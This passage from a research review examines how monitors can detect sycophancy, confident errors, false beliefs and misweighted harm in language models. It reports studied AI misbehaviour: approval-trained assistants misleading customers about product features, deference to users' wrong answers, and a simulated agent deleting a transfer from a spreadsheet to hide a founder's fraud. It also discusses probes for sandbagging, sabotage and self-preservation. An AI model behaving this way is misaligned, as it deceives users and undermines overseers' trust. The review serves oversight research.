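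Truth probes have not settled this question either. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on four other kinds of truth generalized across those kinds but not to sycophantic answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. We would expect this result if the model's belief had changed, but also if the probes didn't work on this kind of answer.

Shapira and colleagues instead trained a probe on sycophantic responses. It classified more than 98% of responses correctly on new questions and reworded prompts, but only about half when the user challenged an answer the model had already given. Its AUROC was still about 0.8 in that case, so the threshold caused most of the drop, as it did for some of the lie probes. Even where the probe did well, it may have detected whether the response repeated the user's suggestion rather than whether the model disbelieved it.

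The model's written reasoning is another place to look. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) studied five models that reason about images before answering. When a model gave in to a user's wrong answer, it nearly always did so in both its reasoning and its final answer. A monitor reading the reasoning would therefore rarely see a model work out the right answer and then give the user's answer instead.

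The researchers then took cases in which a model had given in to every kind of pressure they tried. They left the user's claim in place but replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the claim. This restored 79.2% of the correct answers to mathematics problems but only 31.4% of those about pathology images. The mathematical errors therefore seem to come mostly from the altered reasoning. With the pathology images, the models usually gave the user's answer even with their own correct reasoning restored, which looks more like deference.

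Reasoning that appears sincere is not conclusive evidence that the model believes its answer, because it may leave out what influenced that answer. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found signs of sycophancy in the activations that were not visible in the text.

### Training a model to please customers

The clearest evidence of knowing agreement comes from an experiment that controlled both the training and the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a shop where an assistant could see a table of product features hidden from the customer, and compared Llama 3 8B before and after training it to satisfy customers. When the table showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the original model claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases, and the trained model did so in 67.9%.

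To check whether the model had become confused about the products, they asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability of each answer as a measure of belief. They then compared these beliefs with its claims:

index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a statement, y is 1 if the model tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false, and r is the correlation between p and y. The index is 0 if the model's claims depend entirely on its beliefs and 1 if the two are unrelated. It rose by about 0.29 after the training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, not less able to recognise it. A lie detector could in principle catch false claims that the model still recognises as false.

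It would be less useful when the table didn't say whether the product had the feature. In those cases, the trained model claimed that the product had the feature 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. The model had no information to the contrary, so these claims need not conflict with any of its beliefs.

The customers in this experiment expressed no opinion about the product, so approval training can evidently distort answers even without a stated view to agree with. But the assistant did know what the customers hoped to hear. It is less clear whether such training can change a model's judgments when the model doesn't know what the user wants. If the training taught the assistant to believe that popular medicines are safe, the assistant would give the same wrong answer whether or not the patient stated an opinion, and comparing the two answers would not reveal the false belief.

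### Moral and social sycophancy

Users also ask models to approve of their behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. When readers had blamed the writer, leading models said the writer was not at fault 51% of the time on average. They also tested models on 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including deception and self-harm, and report that models tend to affirm users even in harmful contexts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes related patterns, such as accepting a user's one-sided story about someone who isn't there, or praising a plan without enough criticism.

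Such approval could be knowing agreement, or the model might sincerely think the behaviour is acceptable, which would be an evaluative error. One way to investigate is to present the same conflict from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) counts a model as morally sycophantic if it clears both parties, since this requires inconsistent judgments. The test shows that the verdict depends on who is asking, but the model could still sincerely believe each verdict in the conversation where it gives it.

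The findings about factual sycophancy may not apply to moral or social sycophancy. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, removing the 1,000 weights had no consistent effect on either. In Llama, for instance, the rate of reversing a moral judgment under pressure fell only from 33% to 28%. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B represents sycophancy about facts and about opinions similarly, while Llama 3.1 8B represents them more separately.

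Suppose a man gives his father the two medicines without mentioning the risk of bleeding, because he doesn't want to worry him, and the assistant tells the son that this was kind. The father later describes the same events to the assistant. If it tells him that his son wronged him, comparing the two conversations exposes the sycophancy. If it tells him that hiding the risk was kind, its judgments are consistent, and someone would need a separate moral standard to object to them.

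## Confidence and consistency checks

Comparing answers from two conversations can expose an error even if the model never lies. Two families of methods use such comparisons. One tests for uncertainty, assuming that a model will give varying answers to a question it can't answer. The other tests whether the model's answers to logically linked questions can all be true. Both can work from the model's replies alone, without an answer key.

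### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aim to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, a model asked twice for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may give the right one first and then a slightly different, wrong one.

Their method samples ten answers to a question. Another language model then judges which answers mean the same thing, by checking whether each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" end up in one group. The semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

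SE = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability that an answer falls in a given group, and the sum is over all the groups. The simplest version estimates p as the group's share of the ten answers.

Suppose someone asks the assistant ten times whether the two medicines are safe together. Five answers say yes, three warn of bleeding, and two say it depends on the dose. The entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of 2.30. If all ten answers have the same meaning, they form one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0, whether the answers are correct or wrongly say "safe".

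Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from the exact wording reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.698. Semantic entropy sometimes flags correct answers too. In one case, a model gave the launch date of a television service as both "1998" and "1 October 1998", and the step that groups answers by meaning treated these as different.

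Farquhar and colleagues write that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data. In a University of Oxford news release (2024), Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come from systems that do something bad confidently and systematically.

### Errors that repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of detector on errors that a model repeated in all 15 of its sampled answers and on errors that varied from sample to sample. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and two sets of questions.

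| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result in the first row was almost guaranteed, since the researchers picked these errors for their consistency. The other rows are more informative. A model that repeats an error also tends to give it a high probability, and often endorses it when asked. The probe, which was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, did best. But it may have learned which kinds of question the models tend to get wrong, so its success doesn't necessarily mean that the models doubted their answers.

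Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the repeated ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this continues, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. The researchers suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause but did not test this.

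### Confident errors about things the model knows

A model can be confidently wrong without holding a false belief. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model is certain of a wrong answer although it knows the right one. They asked each question six times and kept only those the model always answered correctly. Then they asked these questions again after a slightly different introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project. When the model got one wrong, they measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. In 10% to 40% of the errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

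The introductions in that study were somewhat odd, and one contained deliberate spelling mistakes. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) therefore used 56 prompts that resemble ordinary requests. When models gave a wrong answer despite knowing the right one, they did so with high certainty in 9% to 43% of cases on average, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Even instructions to be accurate could cause such errors. Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but named the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

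To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers shifted their activations in the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on trivia questions the models seemed to know, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions they had never answered correctly. The difference supports classifying the two groups of errors separately, although most errors in both groups remained.

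These confident errors aren't sincere false beliefs as defined here, because the model gives the right answer in other settings. *HACK* has a separate category for a model that lacks the right answer and is certain of a wrong one, which it may have memorised or made up. Sincere factual errors would usually fall into that category, but both studies concentrate on errors a model makes despite knowing the right answer.

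Repeating the same prompt won't reveal a confident error of this kind, but rewording it may produce the right answer. It may take several rewordings, because the high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more often than other errors did.

### Asking linked questions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a method for finding mistakes in answers that nobody can yet verify. The method uses questions whose true answers must satisfy some logical relation and checks whether the model's answers satisfy it too. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40% for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check can't identify which.

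One test checked GPT-4's forecasts against four consistency rules. The forecasts failed the negation rule, that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 1, by a wide margin in 10.9% of cases. The rate of such failures was 12.5% for rewording, which shouldn't change a forecast, and 16.0% for quantities that can only move one way, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest. It was 58.8% for Bayes' rule, which links the conditional probabilities of two events. Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut negation failures to 2.9%, but failures on rewording and Bayes' rule rose somewhat.

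Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten rules and put the violations on a common scale. They treat a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. If the model gives probability a to a claim and b to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

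An assistant that assigns a probability of 0.9 to "the medicines are safe together" and 0.6 to "they are not safe together" has a violation score of about 0.34, far above the researchers' threshold of 0.01. If it assigns 0.95 and 0.05, which add up to 1, the score is 0. A false belief therefore passes this check if the assistant holds it consistently, as with contrast-consistent search.

Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that broke fewer consistency rules also made better forecasts, with correlations above 0.9 for some rules. However, adjusting one forecaster's answers to make them more consistent did not improve its accuracy. Consistency therefore seems to indicate a good forecaster more than it improves forecasts. Enforcing the negation rule did help on logic puzzles, where the premises settle many of the answers. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for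 Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) reports gains for both models tested, mainly on questions they had previously marked as unknown.

A model may also contradict itself without holding a false belief. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 simple questions and four logical variations of each. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 86.6% of them. On this second measure, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3%, and o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, scored 96.9%. Many failures came from stacked negations, such as whether it is "NOT the case that it is NOT true" that cats are mammals. A model that gets this wrong has probably misread the negations and still believes that cats are mammals.

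More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on nested negations from 50% to 94%, but lowered its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, because the model kept answering that the matter could not be determined. A monitor should therefore ask linked questions in plain language, or it will mostly find parsing errors.

### When a false belief has to collide with others

A false belief produces a contradiction only if the model also holds beliefs that together rule it out. The table shows two versions of the assistant that both wrongly believe the two medicines don't raise the risk of bleeding.

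| Claim | Isolated error | Coherent error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both medicines slow clotting | 95% | 95% |
| Combining any two medicines that slow clotting raises the risk of bleeding | 95% | 5% |
| This combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5% | 5% |
| Lowest probability of the third claim that fits the first two | 90% | 0% |

The first two claims imply the third, so the third must be at least as probable as the first two both being true. For the first assistant, that probability is at least 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90, but it gives the third claim 0.05 and fails the check. The second assistant also wrongly gives the general rule 0.05, so its lower limit is 0.95 + 0.05 − 1 = 0 and it passes. It has more false beliefs than the first assistant, but the check detects none of them.

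A model's probabilities will pass every consistency check if they come from a single probability distribution over complete descriptions of the world. That distribution need not favour the true description, so a model can pass every check and still hold false beliefs.

This suggests that the checks should work best on mistakes that bear on many other questions, such as those about basic physics or anatomy, because a capable model can hardly keep all its answers consistent with them. They should work less well on a mistake about last month's change to a dosing guideline, which may bear on almost nothing else the model has learned. Some planted facts that models kept defending when challenged were similarly isolated, such as events after the end of the training data.

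Consistency checks can miss even a belief that conflicts with the model's other beliefs if nobody asks the questions that would reveal the conflict. If a monitor asks the first assistant only whether the combination is safe and whether it is dangerous, its answers will be consistent. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing the checks doesn't show that a model is free of errors.

Researchers can check moral judgments in the same way. *Incoherent by Design* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers three moral questions about a scenario. AI agents and human annotators help translate the answers into logical statements, and the test then checks each pair of statements for contradictions. An assistant that considers internal bleeding a serious harm after a car accident but not after a dose of medicine might fail, unless it could point to a relevant difference. An assistant that never regards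 internal bleeding as serious would pass, because its answers would be consistent.

### Falsehoods copied from people

Many false beliefs are widespread and fairly coherent, and models learn from what people write. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, the best-known test of such errors. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the model's training data, so that training to predict text favours it. Their 817 questions invite common misconceptions about subjects such as health, law and superstition. GPT-3, for example, answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles a lot may cause arthritis.

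The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse, and this result attracted the most attention. A larger model learns its training text better, including any superstitions in it. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you can't see anything, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

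Two further experiments suggest that the models gave wrong answers because they were reproducing misconceptions, not just because the questions were odd. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Rewording the original questions hardly changed the scores. A check based on rewording would therefore have missed many of these errors, and semantic entropy would presumably have missed the false answers that the model gave with high probability.

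It is less clear that GPT-3 believed what it said. Its truthfulness depended heavily on the prompt, which suggests that some of its answers were predictions of what a person would write. The researchers had also discarded many questions that GPT-3 reliably answered correctly, so the 58% figure doesn't show how often it repeated misconceptions in general.

TruthfulQA is now a poor guide to what models believe. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a model may score well because it was trained on them. Developers also no longer release assistants trained only to predict text, and Lin and colleagues expected further training to improve truthfulness more than increasing model size alone.

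*MedRedFlag* (2026) tested how models respond to real health questions that rest on a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88% of cases but accommodated it in 73%, for instance by giving advice that took it for granted, so many of its responses must have done both. In those cases GPT-5 evidently recognised the misconception, so the problem was not a false belief. The 12% of responses that didn't address the assumption could include sincere errors, but a model may also leave a mistake uncorrected because the user didn't ask about it. GPT-5 is no longer among the leading models, and the study covers misconceptions that doctors already recognise, so it can't show how often newer models share a mistake that experts also make.

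### Which sincere errors the checks catch

The table shows what each check would probably find if the assistant gave the patient a wrong answer about the two medicines.

| State of the assistant | Repeat the question | Change the prompt | Ask linked questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No settled belief | Answers vary | Answers vary | Contradictions likely |
| Knows the danger, but some prompts trigger a confident error | Same wrong answer | Right answer under some prompts | Contradictions possible |
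| Isolated false belief | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer | Contradiction, if someone asks the right questions |
| False belief supported by other false beliefs | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer | No contradiction |
| Consistent evaluative error | Same verdict | Same verdict | No contradiction |

Only the last three rows are sincere errors in the full sense. Of these, the checks can catch the isolated false belief, and a weakly held belief may also show up as variation between samples.

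After a monitor finds a contradiction, developers still have to decide which belief to correct. If they trained the first assistant in the clotting example only to be consistent, it might learn that the combination is dangerous, or it might give up its correct belief that combining such medicines raises the risk of bleeding. In the second case, the same questions would no longer reveal the mistake.

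## How models represent harm

An assistant that never counts internal bleeding as serious can pass every consistency check, so a monitor would need another way to detect errors about harm itself. Researchers have trained probes for harmfulness much like the probes for truth, but a high score could mean that the model expects an action to injure someone, that it knows people call the action harmful, or that it treats the harm as a reason against the action. A model with an evaluative error gives harm too little weight, but it may still expect the injury and know that people call the action harmful. A monitor could then look for harm that the model recognises but gives too little weight.

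### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, so a model might represent harm, or it might only have a habit of refusing. To find out which, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the software adds formatting after the request.

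Researchers collected harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted, and found where each group's activations cluster. They then examined the model's mistakes, the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless ones it refused. At the end of the request, activations for these mistakes were closer to the cluster that matched the request's harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to the cluster that matched the model's decision. The model therefore seems to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, and the two can conflict.

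The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request by subtracting one average from another, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth. They found a refusal direction in a similar way at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Adding either direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, so the refusals alone could not show that the directions represent different things. The researchers therefore followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from a harmful request changed the answer from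 "Certainly" to "No".

The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, because a direction that only triggered refusals would not make the model agree. The unchanged "No" is less informative, because the model may have answered "No" about the cake whether or not it judged the request harmful. In a forum discussion of the study, Zhao and colleagues explained that the refusal direction mainly makes a model output words of refusal, and "No" is one of them. Their conference slides also show this direction producing "No" for a harmful request, where the correct answer is "Certainly".

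Models probably also use more than two directions to represent harm and refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies from one category of risk to another, so a probe trained on requests about crime might work poorly on requests about medicines. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found several independent directions that control refusal.

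The most useful result for detecting sincere errors is that training models to accept harmful requests had very little effect on the harmfulness reading. A model can evidently still represent a request as harmful after it has learned to accept it.

### The harm reading as a safeguard

Zhao and colleagues used the reading to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activations are closer to. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, while Llama Guard 3 correctly classified only 17.8%.

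It did less well in a later comparison. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fitted harmfulness directions in 12 small models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests for each. The paper then tested its own probe and four public detectors on new requests, including harmless ones that look harmful.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
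| --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe (average of 12 models) | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The two comparisons may be compatible. These requests were plainly worded, which suits a text-based detector, while the persuasive requests had a hidden purpose. ShieldGemma missed about 70% of harmful requests despite its AUROC of 0.939.

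Four of the 12 models had no training as assistants, and another four had been modified by other people to no longer refuse. The probe worked almost equally well on all of them. Models therefore seem to learn what counts as a harmful request from ordinary text, before anyone trains them to refuse.

However, the direction depends on how one reads the activations. Llorente-Saguer compared a direction based on all the tokens of a request with one based on the last token of the prompt. Both separated harmful requests from harmless ones well, even though they were about 73 degrees apart, where 90 would mean unrelated. A low similarity between directions therefore doesn't show that they represent different things. This weakens one of the arguments of Zhao and colleagues, who also took their two directions from different places in the prompt, so the case for separate representations depends mainly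 on the clusters and the change to "Certainly".

Training can also change the direction that represents harm. A probe fitted before Gemma 3 was trained as an assistant detected only 17.5% of harmful requests after that training, while a probe fitted to the trained model detected 75.1%. A developer who kept using the old probe might conclude that the model no longer represented harm.

### What the probes have learned to read

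The labels in these experiments come from lists of requests that researchers consider harmful. Most of the requests would also lead to injury or loss if carried out, so a probe could learn either the expected injury or the norm against such requests. It could also learn something irrelevant, such as punctuation. All the harmful requests on one of Llorente-Saguer's lists ended with a full stop, and almost none of the harmless ones did. Before he removed the punctuation, a detector that used only the final character had an AUROC above 0.99.

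A harmfulness probe might also detect badness in general, not only harm. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asked models to rate how moral an action is and how grammatical a sentence is, and reports that some models conflate different kinds of good. In such a model, the probe might flag a harmless sentence because it is clumsily worded.

None of these probes measures how much weight a model gives to harm, since they still work on models that accept harmful requests. This is an advantage for a monitor that compares the harm a model recognises with the decision it makes.

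In the medicines example, the danger lies in the assistant's answer. The patient's question is harmless, so a probe applied to the request should give it a low score. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions at positions in the response as well as the prompt, so a monitor might be able to detect harm in an answer too. But *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports negative results for three methods of predicting harmful actions from activations. As the title suggests, a probe may respond to the situation in the prompt and reveal little about what the model will do. A high score while the assistant discusses blood thinners could just mean that the conversation is about something dangerous.

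### Recognising harm and going ahead

A model that does something harmful may have missed the harm, or recognised it and gone ahead. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that these cases need different safeguards. In one of their simulations, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who is closing his company. It sends 11 investors a notice of how much money is left to distribute, and later reads a lawyer's instruction not to send one before she has approved the figure. When an investor asks why the amount looks low, it drafts a reply that omits a $35,000 transfer to Marcus, then deletes the transfer from the spreadsheet. It refuses only when Marcus asks it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

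GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it refused to send the notice because the figure would mislead investors. It was therefore able to recognise the problem, but it may not have done so in the first run. Lynch and colleagues compared nearby runs and read the model's written reasoning, which they treat with caution because it may not be faithful.

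If a harmfulness probe's score rose as the model deleted the transfer, the model had probably recognised the harm. It might still have sincerely thought that helping Marcus mattered more, or it might have known that it was doing wrong. Asking the model about the deletion afterwards could help to distinguish these. If it calls the deletion wrong, it still holds the norm but failed to follow it, whereas if it defends the deletion, it may hold a mistaken value.

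Misaligned models often seem to keep the ordinary standard of what counts as harmful. Models that Vaugrante and colleagues trained on bad examples rated themselves as more harmful, which they could hardly do without some idea of what people call harmful. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, a forum post, adds that such models named goals like "world domination" when asked what they would do without oversight. Even if training merely taught them to describe themselves as villains, that description still relies on the ordinary standard.

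To detect an evaluative error, a monitor also has to measure weight. The steering experiments suggest a way to do this. If H is the model's harm reading and P is the probability that it advises against an action, one could raise H by a small amount δ and calculate

weight = [P(H + δ) − P(H)] / δ

In the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, altering activations to raise the harm reading led to more refusals, so harm had a positive weight in the models' decisions. The weight should be close to zero in a model that recognises harm but doesn't take it into account. Zhao and colleagues didn't use their method to measure this weight, and altering activations can have side effects, so the measurement would need testing on models whose values are known.

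A simpler version needs only the model's replies. A monitor could describe the same treatment with side effects ranging from a small bruise to a fatal haemorrhage, and check whether the advice changes. If it barely changes, the model may think the harm is acceptable, or it may simply have learned to comply. The monitor would therefore also have to ask the model whether the harm is acceptable.

### The medicines example, with and without the norm

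Suppose a monitor asks the assistant whether taking the two medicines together causes internal bleeding, whether most people would call that harmful, and whether a patient should avoid the combination. The table shows what the assistant would say if it answered honestly.

| State of the assistant | Expects bleeding | Says people would call bleeding harmful | Advises against the combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
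| No error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factual error | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluative error, norm known | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evaluative error, norm lost | Yes | No | No |

The easiest assistant to detect is the one that predicts bleeding and represents it as something people consider harmful, but still describes the combination as safe. A monitor can find this mismatch without having to assess how harmful bleeding is.

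The assistant that has lost the norm shows no such mismatch. But losing the norm has led it to make a factual error as well as an evaluative one. It claims that people don't regard internal bleeding as harmful. This is false, as anyone can check by asking them.

A model probably won't easily lose a norm this common, because predicting text requires knowing what people fear and complain about. The harm reading was already present in models that hadn't been trained as assistants. A model could more easily be wrong about norms that people rarely write down, such as how much minor bleeding patients will tolerate for good pain relief.

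The mismatch shows that the assistant disagrees with what it takes to be common opinion, but the assistant may still be right, like a person who objects to a cruel custom that everyone around them accepts. It might have a good reason for its advice, for instance that the patient's condition is more dangerous than the bleeding. A monitor should therefore ask for the reason before counting the mismatch as an error.

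### Measuring moral judgments

Comparing what a model recognises with what it advises works only if its advice is stable. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test of this in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They wrote 687 scenarios with a clear answer, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to tell a white lie. Each scenario offered two actions. They gave each one to 28 models in six forms, combining three question templates with both orders of the actions, and sampled several answers to each form.

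They measured how much the wording mattered with

consistency = 1 − average of KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

Here p_z gives the probabilities of the two actions under wording z, p̄ is their average over all six wordings, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A model that answers the same way under every wording scores 1, even if it always chooses to run over the pedestrian. A model that always chose one action under three of the wordings and the other action under the other three would score 0, with logarithms to base 2.

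Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some were unsure even in the clear cases, in part because the wording affected their answers. A few had firm preferences in the ambiguous cases, and the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed especially strongly with one another.

Models' verdicts on everyday conflicts are less stable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 conflicts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They rewrote each one in 11 ways that kept the underlying dispute, then had four models judge every version. Small changes, such as removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, not much more than the verdicts varied by chance. Changing the point of view, such as telling the story in the third person, altered 24.3%.

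The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered even more. They tried asking for the explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions to a separate message, and giving no instructions. Only 35.7% of cases received the same verdict under all three formats. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers had balanced this sample across the types of verdict, so it contained more difficult cases than usual. With no instructions, the models also gave free-form advice, which another model had to sort into categories. Even two human readers agreed on the categories only 66.1% of the time.

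Under the working definition of belief, a verdict that depends on who tells the story is hardly a moral belief, so a monitor shouldn't report it as a mistaken value. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, similarly concludes that although models generally look averse to harm in moral tests, this doesn't show that they have stable moral beliefs. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the principles a model endorses and its judgments of particular cases. An assistant might agree that internal bleeding is a serious harm and still call the combination safe, so a monitor should test the model's judgment of the case as well as the principle.

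A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) compared the verdicts and reasons that people and models gave on 500 moral questions. The models' verdicts often matched the majority's, but their reasons gave different emphasis to considerations such as harm, respect, justice and keeping promises. This difference could affect later advice. If the assistant advises against combining the two medicines only because a leaflet forbids it, it may change its advice when a new edition omits the warning, even though it still predicts bleeding. Stated reasons aren't always the real ones, though, so they are weaker evidence of how much weight a model gives each consideration than a change in its advice would be.

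### Eighteen indicators of misaligned thinking

In *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) aim to detect misaligned thinking more directly. They break misaligned behaviour down into 18 "misalignment indicators", smaller thought processes that occur in different kinds of misconduct. They trained linear probes for these indicators on automatically generated conversations, then tested the probes on benchmarks outside the training data and on ordinary conversations. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.935, about as good as a strong language model judging the same cases, and raised few false alarms on harmless conversations.

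Zhou and colleagues tested five kinds of behaviour: strategic deception, deliberate underperformance, covert sabotage of code, self-preservation and sycophancy. The first three require a model to hide something, so indicators that respond to concealment should stay low when a model is sincerely wrong. Self-preservation and sycophancy don't require deceit. A model can argue openly that nobody should shut it down, or sincerely overrate the user's opinion, so indicators of the thinking behind these behaviours could be high even when the model says what it believes.

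For the medicines, the most useful indicator would fire when a model notices a harm and sets it aside. It might catch an assistant that regards bleeding as bad but decides that reassuring the patient matters more. It would probably miss an assistant that doesn't see bleeding as a harm, because that assistant has nothing to set aside. If a model merely reports a false fact from an old leaflet, its thinking may be the same as when it reports a true one, so no indicator of misaligned thinking should fire.

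An indicator also depends on what its designers count as misaligned thinking. If they treat every argument for accepting a risk as a rationalisation, the indicator may flag a doctor's ordinary weighing of side effects against benefits.

### Whose standard of harm?

Any method that flags evaluative errors needs a standard of what is harmful. Nearly everyone agrees that a driver shouldn't run over a pedestrian, but people disagree about whether to help a terminally ill parent to die, an ambiguous scenario in the 2023 survey. If a monitor treats its designers' answer as correct in both cases, it will report moral disagreement as an error. Probes don't solve this, since the label-free methods that Canavan and colleagues tested assigned political claims about as much confidence as arithmetic.

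One option is to define harm by the developer's published rules, which give a monitor a definite text to apply and which users can read. But the rules differ between companies, and some companies have none. When Lynch and colleagues assessed a case of sabotage by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they used Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as a reference because Google had published nothing comparable. A company can also be mistaken about harm or have a commercial interest in defining it leniently.

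Another answer is to follow public opinion. Delphi, an early system for moral judgment, learned from 1.75 million human judgments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of these came from educated crowdworkers in the United States. It also describes the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Countries fell into three main groups with different preferences. Larger models agree closely with the overall results, but they tend to choose the majority's option almost every time, even where people are divided, which would misrepresent how much people disagree.

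*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of US adults. It used moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgments by a small set of basic concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Most models gave more weight than the average American to the concerns that liberals emphasise, and more capable models differed more from the average. These findings are preliminary because the study used few questions. Even if they hold, we can't tell from the survey whether the models are becoming biased, whether they are reasoning better than the average person, or whether their developers have different values from the public.

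A third view gives priority to the people who would bear the harm. This works well for the medicines, because the patient would suffer any bleeding and is entitled to accept some risk in return for relief. It works less well when an action affects many people who disagree, or someone who can't be consulted.

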